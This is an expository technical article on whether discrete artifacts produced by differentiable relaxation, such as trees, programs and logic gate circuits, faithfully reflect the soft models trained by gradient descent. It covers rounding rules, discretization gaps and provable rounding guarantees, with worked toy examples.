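# Whether interpretable artifacts obtained through differentiable relaxation faithfully reflect the behavior that was optimized

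## What does it mean for a rounded result to be faithful to what was optimized?

Differentiable relaxation trains a discrete object, such as a decision tree, a short program or a circuit of logic gates, with methods that work only on continuous quantities. A decision tree must test one feature at each branch, and a circuit must use one gate at each position. The relaxed version replaces each of these choices with a weighted mixture of all the options, and gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, adjusts the weights. After training, a rounding step keeps only one option from each mixture. The result is discrete and sometimes short enough for a person to read, which is much of the technique's appeal in interpretable machine learning.

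However, gradient descent optimizes the relaxed model, not the rounded one that a person reads. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) object to reinforcement learning methods that first train a neural network or a relaxed tree and then convert it into a readable tree. They write that the conversion introduces "a mismatch between the optimized policy and the model obtained for interpretation", where a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Their own method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree discrete throughout training, so it needs no conversion.

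The soft model is the continuous model that gradient descent trains, and the hard model is the discrete model that rounding produces from it. The artifact is what a person reads, such as a program, a tree, a circuit, a list of concepts, or a text prompt.

### Relax, train, round, read

Gradient descent relies on how the error changes when a parameter changes slightly, but a slight change usually leaves a discrete choice the same. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro et al., 2023) illustrates this with a score $s$ that gives an output of 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Moving $s$ from 0.7 to 0.8 leaves the output at 1, so the error doesn't change. The derivative is zero everywhere except at $s = 0$, where the output jumps and the derivative is undefined. Even when 1 is the wrong output, the derivative doesn't show that lowering $s$ would help.

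The usual way out is the softmax function. Each option $g$ has a trainable score $\theta_g$, and its weight in the mixture is

$$q_g = \frac{\exp(\theta_g/\tau)}{\sum_h \exp(\theta_h/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau > 0$ sets how spread out the weights are. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, three options get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 5$ the weights are nearly even (0.40, 0.33, 0.27), and at $\tau = 0.5$ the leading option already holds 0.87. Many training recipes therefore start with a high temperature and lower it as they go, which is called annealing. In a differentiable logic gate network, as Gerlach (2026) describes it in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, each neuron typically evaluates all 16 Boolean functions of its two inputs and outputs their average under these weights.

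Relaxation works only if the rest of the model can accept a weighted average of the options. As Niculae and colleagues point out, a compiler cannot run something that is 60% one program and 40% another. Anyone who wants to get a program from gradient descent therefore has to build a network whose parts can be mixed meaningfully, then translate it into code at the end. Softmax also never gives any option a weight of exactly zero, so rounding always changes the weights, if only slightly.

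The standard rounding rule, argmax, keeps the option with the largest weight. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example where this doesn't produce the Boolean function nearest the mixture. A neuron puts weight 0.4 on the gate that passes on its first input A, 0.3 on the gate that passes on its second input B, and 0.3 on the gate "A or B". For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the mixture outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The nearest Boolean function is "A or B", which outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, but argmax picks "pass on A", which outputs 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two gates with weight 0.3 both output 1 on (0,1), where their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds 0.4, but argmax compares each gate's weight separately.

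A second problem comes from the rest of the network. The soft model averages the discrete choices and runs once on the result, whereas averaging over hard models would mean running each one and averaging the outputs. Niculae and colleagues write this as replacing $\mathbb{E}[g(Z)]$ by $g(\mathbb{E}[Z])$, where $Z$ is the discrete choice and $g$ is everything downstream of it. The two are equal if $g$ is linear, which deep networks usually are not. Suppose a later component computes $z(1-z)$. It outputs 0 in any hard model, where $z$ is 0 or 1, but 0.25 in a soft model with $z = 0.5$, a signal that no discrete choice can produce. Training can make use of that signal, which rounding then removes.

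Two refinements try to bring training closer to the discrete model. One is the Gumbel-softmax, from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. If the options have probabilities $\pi_i$, one can draw a random choice by adding independent noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, with $u_i$ uniform between 0 and 1, to each $\log \pi_i$ and taking the largest sum. Jang and colleagues replace "taking the largest" with a softmax:

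$$y_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/\tau}}$$

where $r_i$ is the sum of the log probability and the noise for option $i$.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the uniform draws are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise terms are then about −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding them to the log probabilities gives −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24, so the second option has the largest sum although the first is more probable. At $\tau = 1$ the sample is (0.20, 0.66, 0.14), and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is (0.00, 1.00, 0.00) to two decimals. At low temperatures, the network therefore trains on inputs that are almost discrete, and gradients still pass through. But low temperatures also make the gradients noisy, so in practice Jang and colleagues anneal to a small temperature above zero.

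The other refinement, the straight-through estimator, computes the output with the discrete choice but updates the parameters using the slope of a soft version. In the coin example, let $s = 0.2$, so that the output is 1, and let the correct answer be 0 with squared error as the loss. The loss has slope 2 with respect to the output. The true slope of the output with respect to $s$ is zero, so the estimator uses the slope of the sigmoid curve instead, which is about 0.25 at 0.2. (The oldest variant uses a slope of 1.) The product is about 0.5, so a step of size 1 takes $s$ to roughly −0.3, and the output flips to 0. Niculae and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient is incorrect from an optimization point of view, because it belongs to a different function, but say it is often informative enough to learn from. *Mind the Gap* (2025) combines the two ideas for logic gate networks, with Gumbel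 noise on the gate weights and a discrete gate in every forward computation.

### Four meanings of "faithful"

Someone who calls a rounded artifact faithful may be answering any of these questions:

1. Does the hard model score as well on the task as the soft model?
2. Does it give the same answers?
3. Is it the best discrete model available?
4. Does the artifact show the computation that produces the behavior?

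Papers mostly report task performance. The discretization gap is the change in that performance when the hard model replaces the soft one, and it can be very large. For addition, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) recorded 90.50% for a soft transformer and 14.16% for the program extracted from it. The gap can also be zero or favor the hard model.

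*DiPRL* (2026), a method for learning programs as reinforcement-learning policies, comes with a formula that shows what drives the loss. A soft program spreads its probability over several paths through the code. Extraction deletes some of the paths and hands their probability to the ones it keeps. The change in expected reward is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,m\,(Q_{\text{keep}} - Q_{\text{del}})\,\big]$$

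where $m$ is the deleted probability, the two $Q$ terms are the average values of the kept and the deleted paths, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts future reward. The average runs over the states that the extracted program visits. Deleting half the probability costs nothing if the paths are equally good. Deleting 5% of it costs a full unit of reward if the deleted paths were worth 0.2 more and $\gamma$ is 0.99, because the small loss recurs at every step. A nearly concentrated soft policy is reassuring, then, but the concentration alone does not settle the matter.

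Two classifiers with equal scores can still give different answers. Suppose each sorts 100 inputs into two classes and gets 90 right. If they err on the same ten inputs, they agree everywhere. If they share no errors, exactly one of them is wrong on each of 20 inputs, so they disagree on all 20, the most possible at that accuracy. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves that the rate of disagreement between a best-fitting classifier and a competitor is at most twice the best classifier's error rate plus whatever extra error one tolerates in the competitor. Real data can come close to such cases. On a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues searched for the most conflicting competitor and found one that was only 1% less accurate than the best model but contradicted it on over 17% of the individuals.

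A hard model may make different errors from the soft model it descends from, even when their accuracies match. Compressed language models are a fairer comparison than independent models, because they too descend from their originals, often by rounding a trained network's weights to fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that answers flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar numbers, so accuracy hardly changes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on some task. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, and in half of those, one model was right and the other wrong on more than 7% of items. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, though with so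 few questions an exact tie can easily be luck. Singh's count omits changes from one wrong answer to another, so the share of changed answers may be higher. Rounding a mixture is coarser than reducing the number of bits per weight, since a weight of 0.4 may become 1, and there is little reason to expect it to change fewer answers.

High output agreement does imply similar accuracy. If two models agree on 98% of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most two percentage points. Output agreement is therefore more informative than the discretization gap, and measuring it doesn't require correct labels.

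Gerlach also defines the discrete optimality gap, which is the excess error of the rounded model over the best discrete model of the same form. If a soft model with 12% error rounds to a hard model with 12% error, but another discrete model would have reached 5%, the discretization gap is zero and the discrete optimality gap is seven points. If a soft model with 2% error rounds to a hard model with 6% error, and no discrete model does better than 6%, the discretization gap is four points and the discrete optimality gap is zero. Measuring the discretization gap takes two evaluations, but finding the best discrete model means searching a space that grows exponentially. Ten neurons with 16 possible gates each allow about a trillion networks.

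Faithfulness matters to readers of the artifact as well as to engineers, because people draw conclusions from what a tree or a program leaves out. If a tree for loan decisions never tests income, a reader may conclude that income does not matter for the task. That conclusion is unsafe if the tree omits income only because of rounding.

The question about computation is the most demanding. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) gives the example of sorting algorithms. Many different procedures put a list in order, and the sorted list does not show which one ran. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation as faithful in the explanatory sense to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's own on the same inputs. Matching outputs are not sufficient. A rounded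 network can be compared with its soft model neuron by neuron, and the logic gate from earlier would match poorly, because the soft model has 0.6 where the hard one has 0. A tree fitted to a neural network's decisions has no layers to compare.

Good task performance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Niculae and colleagues report an earlier experiment on a task whose correct hidden structure was known. Relaxations and straight-through methods performed similarly on the task, but the relaxations were worse at recovering that structure.

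### Artifacts that replace a model and artifacts that describe one

Which of these questions matters most depends on how the artifact is used. If a program or tree replaces the soft model, its text is the computation that runs, so a reader who can follow it will not be wrong about the mechanism. A discretization gap then lowers quality, perhaps seriously, but does not misinform anyone. The risk is that someone will establish a claim on the soft model, such as a benchmark or safety test result, and apply it to the hard one without repeating the test.

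In interpretability research, a circuit is a small set of a network's components, with the connections between them, that supposedly accounts for some behavior. The network stays in use and the circuit describes it, so a faithful circuit has to make the same mistakes as the network. A circuit that outscores the network has misdescribed it. A decision tree replaces a robot's neural policy if the tree steers the robot, but it describes the policy if the neural network keeps steering and the tree appears only in the documentation.

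Descriptions of a network often rely on a substitute model, which can match the network's outputs through a different mechanism. Olah's example uses a transcoder, a component with sparse, more readable parts that is trained to reproduce what a network layer does. This training also involves a relaxation, because the aim is to have few active parts but gradient descent cannot work with a count, so a continuous penalty replaces it. The layer in the example only computes absolute values. When one data point recurred often enough in the training set, the transcoder developed a part that recognized this point and reproduced the memorized answer, because one active part incurs a smaller penalty than three. The layer itself memorizes nothing. Olah worries that the two mechanisms may produce different outputs on inputs outside the training data. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn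 Unfaithful Circuits* finds a related failure in a Boolean toy model with a known answer, where a transcoder spanning several layers matched the model's behavior but replaced a chain of successive steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts.

These toy models were built to exhibit the failure, so they do not show how common it is in large networks, but they do show that matching outputs cannot rule it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, concludes that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a substitute does not imply that the original lacks one. Interventions offer a partial remedy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that researchers can manipulate a feature found in the substitute and observe the effect on the original model's output. A substitute that misrepresents the computation will tend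 to predict effects that do not appear.

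## When does rounding provably preserve the optimized objective?

Some combinations of training objective and rounding rule provably give a hard model whose loss is no higher than the soft model's. Most of the proofs come from combinatorial optimization, the search for the best of a finite but usually very large set of solutions. They do not cover the usual method for producing readable models, which trains on averaged options and rounds with argmax. Toy cases with one, three and a hundred choices show why.

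### Average loss and the loss of an average

If the weights in a soft model are probabilities, we can compute a loss from them in two ways. The sampled objective is the average loss of discrete models drawn at random with those probabilities. The averaged objective is the loss of the single output the network gives when it weights each option by its probability.

Suppose a model outputs one bit, which is 1 with probability $p$, and the loss is the squared distance from a target of 0.5. At $p = 0.5$ the averaged output is 0.5 and its loss is 0. But a hard model outputs either 0 or 1, and both have a loss of 0.25. The sampled objective is therefore 0.25 at every value of $p$, and it shows before any rounding that a loss of 0 is out of reach. For a general target $t$ and a random bit $Z$,

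$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-t)^2\big] = (p-t)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is the averaged objective. The second is the variance of the bit, which is zero only when $p$ is 0 or 1. Training on the averaged objective omits this penalty on values between 0 and 1. With a target of 0.64, the averaged objective reaches its minimum of 0 at $p = 0.64$. The sampled objective simplifies to $0.4096 - 0.28p$, which falls to 0.1296 at $p = 1$. Gradient descent on the sampled objective would therefore push $p$ to 1, where rounding changes nothing.

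Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2018) drew this contrast in *SNAS* for neural architecture search, where an algorithm picks a neural network's operations from a list of candidates. DARTS, an influential search method, averages the candidates' outputs at every connection, while SNAS aims to minimize the expected loss of sampled architectures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, they measured 87.67% accuracy for the soft DARTS network and 54.66% for the discrete network they took from it without retraining. For SNAS, accuracy rose from 88.54% to 90.67% between the same two stages.

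The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. DARTS also discards all but two of the inputs to each node when it extracts the discrete network, and its weights were more spread out at the end of the search. SNAS only approximates the sampled objective, because it draws its samples from a Gumbel-softmax relaxation with a falling temperature. Still, a drop of 33 points is hard to reconcile with the view that the averaged objective is a safe substitute.

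### Fixing one choice at a time

If the choices are independent, the sampled objective is linear in each probability. Write $F(p)$ for the expected loss, and consider bit $i$ while all the other probabilities stay where they are:

$$F(p) = p_i\,F(p \mid Z_i = 1) + (1-p_i)\,F(p \mid Z_i = 0).$$

The expected loss is a weighted average of its values with bit $i$ set to 0 and with bit $i$ set to 1, so at least one of the two settings does not raise it. The method of conditional expectations fixes each bit in turn at such a setting. The expected loss never rises, and once every bit is fixed, it equals the loss of a single discrete model.

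Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, introduce it with a textbook problem: divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Assigning each node by a coin flip separates the ends of an edge half the time, so on average half the edges run between groups, which is 1.5 edges in a triangle. Putting the triangle's first node in group one leaves that average unchanged. Putting the second node there too would lower the average to 1, whereas putting it in group two raises the average to 2. The third node can go in either group, and the result is 2 edges, more than the starting average of 1.5.

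The argument also works for choices with more than two options, since an average of 16 numbers cannot be smaller than all 16 either. *Congruence Decomposition with Neural Block Solvers for Large-Scale PCI Assignment* (2026) uses it to assign identifiers to the cells of a mobile network. The paper's relaxed objective equals the expected loss because no choice is multiplied by itself. Squares would break the equality because a bit that is 1 half the time has an average square of 0.5, while the square of its average is 0.25.

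Argmax has no such guarantee, because it depends only on the probabilities, not the loss. Take three independent bits, each 1 with probability 0.4, and a loss that is 1 if all three are 0 and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is $0.6^3 = 0.216$. Argmax sets every bit to its more probable value, 0, which raises the loss to 1. Of the eight possible models, 000 is the most probable and the only one with nonzero loss. The method of conditional expectations avoids it at the first step. Setting the first bit to 0 would raise the expected loss to 0.36, while setting it to 1 lowers the loss to 0, so the method chooses 1 and the remaining bits no longer matter.

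A trained model would never stop at 0.4, since raising any of the three probabilities lowers the expected loss. The expected loss is an average over discrete models, so it can equal the lowest possible loss only if every model with positive probability attains that loss. The argmax model always has positive probability, so argmax returns a best discrete model at an exact global minimum of the sampled objective. However, *On Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Sengupta and Biamonte, 2022) notes that minimizing functions of this kind is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance efficiently. Gradient descent will often stop short of the minimum, and in those cases the rounding rule matters.

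### Entry-wise concavity

Conditional expectations are hard to compute in general, because an average over $n$ bits has $2^n$ terms. Karalias and Loukas worked on problems where the average can be computed without summing every term. Their neural network reads a graph and outputs the probability that each node belongs to the solution. For the problem of finding the largest clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to one another, the training loss needs only products $p_i p_j$ for pairs of nodes. The trained loss then certifies that a good solution exists. If the expected value of the objective being minimized is 5, some solution must have a value of at most 5, since an average cannot be lower than every value in it. Random sampling would eventually find a comparable solution, because if the objective cannot be negative, each sample has at least a 50% chance of a value no more than twice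 the average. Karalias and Loukas prefer to round with conditional expectations, which is deterministic.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation*, found that the proof doesn't need an expected value at all. It needs only a relaxed function with a suitable shape. A function $h$ on $[0,1]^n$ is entry-wise concave if

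$$\gamma\,h(x) + (1-\gamma)\,h(x') \le h\big(\gamma x + (1-\gamma)x'\big)$$

for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and any two points $x$ and $x'$ that differ in a single entry. Along any one coordinate, the graph of the function lies on or above the straight line between its two ends, so its lowest value is at an end, where the choice is discrete. The condition is weaker than ordinary concavity. For example, $-x_1x_2$ satisfies it, being a straight line in each variable, although the function is not concave.

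Their theorem also deals with constraints. Let $f(X) \ge 0$ be the cost of a discrete solution $X$, and let $g(X) \ge 0$ measure violations, with $g(X) < 1$ exactly when $X$ is allowed. Training minimizes

$$l = f_r + \beta g_r,$$

where $f_r$ and $g_r$ are entry-wise concave relaxations that equal $f$ and $g$ at discrete points, and $\beta$ is larger than the cost of any allowed solution. Suppose training reaches $l < \beta$. Go through the entries in any order and round each one to whichever value gives the lower $l$. The final solution is then allowed, and its cost is at most $l$.

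By entry-wise concavity, no rounding step raises the loss, so the final solution satisfies $f(X) + \beta g(X) \le l < \beta$. If it broke the constraint, $g(X)$ would be at least 1 and the left side at least $\beta$, contradicting this bound. Since $\beta g(X)$ is not negative, $f(X)$ alone is at most $l$. (The original theorem has a strict inequality, but its proof supports only "at most", which is how *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Needs Meta Learning* (Wang and Li, 2023) restates it.) Rounding can thus preserve a property other than accuracy, as long as the training loss penalizes violations heavily enough. Wang and colleagues point out that comparing each entry with a threshold, which is what argmax does for a bit, carries no guarantee.

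The objective in the one-bit example, $(p - 0.5)^2$, is convex, lowest in the middle and highest at the ends, whereas the theorem requires concavity. Squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common training losses, are also convex in a model's output. When that output is linear in a mixture weight, the averaged objective is therefore convex in the weight, so it fails the same condition.

Every function of bits does have a relaxation that meets the condition. One weights the function's value at each discrete point by the probability of drawing that point from independent bits:

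$$h_r(p) = \sum_{X \in \{0,1\}^n} h(X) \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j^{X_j}(1-p_j)^{1-X_j}.$$

For the three-bit loss this gives $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$. This is again the sampled objective, usually known as the multilinear extension, and it predates its use in deep learning. Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan (2011) used it for auctions in *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms*. They directly optimized the expected result of rounding, whereas most earlier algorithms optimized the fractional solution before rounding it. For any fractional point, there is a discrete point with a value at least as low and another with a value at least as high, a fact Sengupta and Biamonte trace to Rosenberg (1972) and Boros and Prékopa (1989). The method of conditional expectations finds a discrete point with a value at least as low as the fractional point's, but argmax may choose one with a higher value.

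The general formula is too long to evaluate beyond a few dozen bits, so practical use depends on finding cases where it has a short form. *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (Bu, Jo and colleagues, 2024) derives short forms for several common conditions, such as selecting an exact number of items. It also improves the rounding by using a greedy procedure instead of a fixed order. Each step compares every possible change to a single entry and makes the best one, until no change improves the objective. The result is no worse than the soft solution. A naive version evaluates the objective $2n$ times per step, so Bu and colleagues compute only the difference each change makes.

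An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives an idea of how much the shape matters. They took a relaxation of the clique problem that satisfies the condition and replaced each entry $x$ with $\sin(9\pi x/2)$, which leaves the values at 0 and 1 unchanged but makes the function oscillate in between. With the same rounding procedure, the cliques found on Twitter graphs fell from 92.6% to 76.8% of the best possible size, and those on synthetic graphs fell from 78.7% to 70.2%. But an oscillating function is also harder to minimize, so part of the drop probably came from training rather than rounding.

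In many applications the cost has no known formula, so a neural network has to learn it from examples. The theorem then assumes that the learned cost is exactly right at discrete points. In a test on covering the nodes of a graph with low-cost edges, Wang and colleagues got an average cost of 44.55 with an entry-wise linear network, against an optimum of 42.69. An unrestricted network with the same rounding gave 68.52. Their other guaranteed design, an entry-wise concave network, gave 49.59, which was worse than the 46.91 from a Gumbel-softmax method with no guarantee. The guarantee ensures only that rounding does not make the soft solution worse, so it is of limited help when that solution is already worse than another method's.

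A lower soft loss also doesn't imply a lower hard loss. The theorem guarantees only that the hard loss is no higher than the soft loss, so soft solutions with losses of 10 and 12 may round to 9 and 5. Bu and Shin (2025), in *On Training-Test (Mis)alignment in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization*, measured how often the order reverses. They generated quadratic problems with 50 bits, drew 100 random soft solutions for each, and compared all 4,950 pairs before and after rounding. Over five trials, the order reversed in 38.0% of pairs when they rounded entries in a fixed order and in 39.6% with the greedy procedure. If the two losses were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%.

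These points were random, and the relationship may be closer at the end of a training run. Bu and Shin also describe their relaxed function as the exact expected value, but it is not quite exact because it contains squares of single entries. These squares make up only 50 of the 2,500 terms, so they are unlikely to explain so many reversals. When Bu and Shin built a softened version of the rounding procedure into the objective, fewer pairs reversed. On a harder problem, though, the versions closest to real rounding barely trained.

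The guarantee also applies only to one loss on one set of data. Wang and Li note that when a network solves many problem instances, a low average loss over the training instances does not ensure a low loss on the next one, and the theorem applies only to instances where the loss is low. For a decision tree or a program, the inequality holds only for the data used to evaluate the loss during rounding and does not extend to other inputs.

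### Nearly certain gates and a bad network

Gerlach proves that concentrated weights do not guarantee that a logic gate network will hardly change when rounded with argmax, even if the soft network is perfectly trained. Researchers often find such weights reassuring because rounding changes each gate very little if, for example, every gate has 99% of its weight on one Boolean function.

His analysis splits the final error into three parts. Let $R_{\text{soft}}$ and $R_{\text{hard}}$ be the expected losses of the trained soft network and its argmax version, and let $R^*_{\text{soft}}$ and $R^*_{\text{hard}}$ be the lowest expected losses achievable by soft and hard networks of the same form, respectively.

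- The training gap, $R_{\text{soft}} - R^*_{\text{soft}}$, is what gradient descent left on the table. It is never negative.
- The relaxation gap, $R^*_{\text{soft}} - R^*_{\text{hard}}$, is never positive, because every hard network is also a soft network with all its weight on single gates.
- The discretization gap, $R_{\text{hard}} - R_{\text{soft}}$, can have either sign.

Their sum is $R_{\text{hard}} - R^*_{\text{hard}}$, the discrete optimality gap.

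For the theorem, Gerlach builds a network of $N$ gates in which only two of the 16 Boolean functions matter, the one that always outputs 0 and the one that always outputs 1. The network adds up the gates' outputs and returns

$$z_0 + \frac{z^* - z_0}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,$$

where $z^*$ is the best possible prediction, $z_0$ is a worse one, and $m$ is a fixed whole number smaller than $N/2$. Each gate puts a weight of $m/N$ on "always 1" and the rest on "always 0". In the soft network every gate then outputs $m/N$, the sum is $m$, and the prediction is exactly $z^*$, so no other setting of the weights can do better. But $m/N$ is below one half, so argmax turns every gate into "always 0", and the prediction becomes $z_0$. A discrete network with exactly $m$ gates set to "always 1" would have predicted $z^*$. The discrete optimality gap is therefore the full difference in loss between $z_0$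 and $z^*$. It doesn't depend on $N$, while the weight on the minority option shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows.

For example, let $N = 100$ and $m = 1$, and let the label be 1 in 64% of cases and 0 otherwise, regardless of the input. Under squared loss, the best constant prediction is 0.64, which has a loss of 0.2304 because the labels vary. A prediction $z$ has an excess loss of $(z - 0.64)^2$ over that amount. Take $z_0 = 0$, so that the network outputs 0.64 times the number of gates that are on. Each gate has 99% of its weight on "always 0" and outputs 0.01 in the soft network. These outputs sum to 1, so the soft network predicts 0.64 and has an excess loss of 0. After argmax, every gate is off, the prediction is 0, and the excess loss is 0.4096. With 10,000 gates, each would have 99.99% of its weight on one function, and the excess loss after rounding would still be 0.4096.

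The problem is visible in the sampled objective before any rounding. If each of the hundred gates is drawn at random, each contributes a variance of 0.0099, so the number of gates that are on has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.99. The expected excess loss is therefore $0.4096 \times 0.99$, or about 0.406. The method of conditional expectations also finds a good network from the same weights. It goes through the gates in order, turns off the first 49, and reaches a tie at the fiftieth. If it leaves that one off, it turns on the fifty-first and turns off all the rest, which gives an excess loss of 0.

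The three toy cases in the table show which losses from argmax rounding were avoidable and which would occur under any rounding rule. In the one-bit case, both hard models are equally bad, so any discrete answer loses 0.25. In the hundred-gate case, the whole loss comes from the choice of rounding rule.

| Case | Training gap | Relaxation gap | Discretization gap | Discrete optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
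| One bit, target 0.5, $p = 0.5$ | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three bits, each 1 with probability 0.4 | 0.216 | 0 | 0.784 | 1 |
| 100 gates, target 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.4096 | 0.4096 |

The theorem shows that a bad optimum exists, not that training will find it. The soft network has many other optima, including the one where a single gate is fully on. Still, if all the gates start with equal scores, they receive equal gradients, stay equal, and end up at exactly the weights in the example. Real logic gate networks also produce their output scores by adding up many gates. In one of the image classifiers that Gerlach trained, the last layer has 80,000 gates for ten classes, or 8,000 per class if it splits them evenly. Whether such networks end up at this kind of bad optimum has to be tested empirically, but Gerlach's measurements at least suggest that the spread of a gate's weights is a poor guide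 to the damage from rounding it.

In a network of that size, computing exact conditional expectations is infeasible because each step would require averaging over every way of completing the remaining gates. Gerlach's substitute fixes one gate, runs the relaxed network once, and uses the resulting loss. He bounds the error of this shortcut by $L(V + P)$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the output, $V$ is the typical spread of the outputs of sampled discrete networks, and $P$ is the distance between their mean output and the output of the relaxed network. In the one-bit case with target 0.5, $V = 0.5$, $P = 0$, and $L = 1$, so the bound is 0.5, while the true error is 0.25. The shortcut is accurate when the gates have settled so firmly that even their combined spread is small. Otherwise, it has the same weakness as the averaged objective, and the guarantee no longer holds.

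### The same loss with different behavior

All of these theorems bound only the value of the objective. Two hard models with the same loss can still make different predictions, like the equally accurate classifiers with no errors in common. If a soft tree is split evenly between two such models, rounding to either one satisfies the theorem, and which one a person reads may depend on the order of a list.

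Rounding can only improve the loss by changing some of the model's outputs, so even an improvement counts as an error if the artifact is meant to describe the soft model.

Matching outputs do not show that the mechanism is preserved either. In the example with a hundred gates, conditional expectations produce a hard network that has optimal loss and predicts 0.64 for every input, exactly as the soft network does. But all hundred gates contribute equally in the soft network, while only gate 51 contributes in the hard one. Someone who read the circuit would conclude that gate 51 is special, although only its place in the rounding order distinguishes it from the others.

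## Why do soft logic gates change behavior when they become Boolean circuits?

Gerlach designed the hundred-gate network in his proof to fail under argmax. Networks trained by gradient descent are a fairer test, and researchers have measured the accuracy of many of them before and after rounding. Some lose almost no accuracy, while others lose a substantial part of it.

### From a mixture of gates to a circuit

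A logic gate network is a classifier made entirely of Boolean gates, such as AND and OR. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) introduced a way to train these networks by gradient descent, mainly because they run very efficiently on digital hardware. Each neuron is a gate that takes two bits from the previous layer and outputs one bit. Two bits have four combinations, and a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible gates. They include XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, two gates that pass on one input unchanged, and two constant gates that ignore their inputs. In the original design, the wiring is random and fixed, so training only chooses each neuron's gate. The neurons in the last layer are divided into one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

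Gradient descent cannot work with bits, so each gate gets a formula that also accepts numbers between 0 and 1. It treats the inputs $a$ and $b$ as the probabilities that two independent bits are 1, and returns the probability that the gate outputs 1. AND becomes $ab$, OR becomes $a+b-ab$, and XOR becomes $a+b-2ab$. For $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, these return 0.48, 0.92 and 0.44. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, they match the Boolean gates. The softmax mixture averages all 16 formulas, and argmax later keeps one gate per neuron. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure to produce image classifiers of up to 61 million gates.

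The assumption of independence often fails because one neuron's output can reach a later neuron by two routes. Suppose a soft neuron outputs 0.5 and a later XOR gate receives that output as both inputs. The soft XOR formula gives $0.5 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. In a Boolean circuit, the two inputs are always equal, so XOR always outputs 0.

Logic gate networks make the effect of rounding easy to see because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, they have no weights or biases of the usual kind. In architecture search, engineers usually retrain a network's ordinary weights after rounding, which can repair, and so hide, any accuracy lost. A Boolean circuit has no such weights to retrain, so its accuracy right after rounding is final unless someone changes the gates themselves.

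Logic gate networks are less useful as a test of readability. The largest of Petersen and colleagues' networks for handwritten digits had 3.2 million gates during training, and about 700,000 remained after software simplified the circuit. *LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) trains the wiring as well and needs only 8,000 gates for 98.45% accuracy on the same digits, but nobody could follow a circuit of that size by eye either.

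### Rounding the gates and rounding the signals

Rounding changes two things at once. Each mixture becomes a single gate, and the signals become bits. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, separates the two effects by measuring accuracy at an intermediate stage, where each neuron already uses its argmax gate but still computes with the continuous formula:

$$A_{\text{soft}} - A_{\text{hard}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{soft}} - A_{\text{mid}})}_{\text{selection gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{mid}} - A_{\text{hard}})}_{\text{computation gap}}$$

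The computation gap depends on the data. If two pixels with brightness 0.8 and 0.6 feed an AND gate, the soft gate returns 0.48, while the Boolean version rounds both pixels to 1 and outputs 1. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kim calculates an average difference of 0.25 for a gate that passes one input through unchanged and 0.22 for AND and OR. Kim's figure for XOR is 0.167, but integrating the same formulas gives 0.375. If every pixel is 0 or 1, the difference is zero at every gate.

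MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, comes close to that case, since 91.3% of its pixel values lie below 0.1 or above 0.9. The computation gap there is only a few tenths of a percentage point. Converting the pixels to bits before training, as Kim does in two of the three datasets, removes the gap, so Kim's claim that it is irreducible holds only for inputs that are not converted. The gap's size also varies from gate to gate, so it may differ somewhat between training methods that settle on different gates, although Kim says it is the same for every method.

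With binary inputs, then, the whole loss is a selection gap. For a single neuron with weights $q_g$ and argmax gate $g^*$, the mixture differs from the chosen gate by

$$\sum_{g \neq g^*} q_g\,(g - g^*),$$

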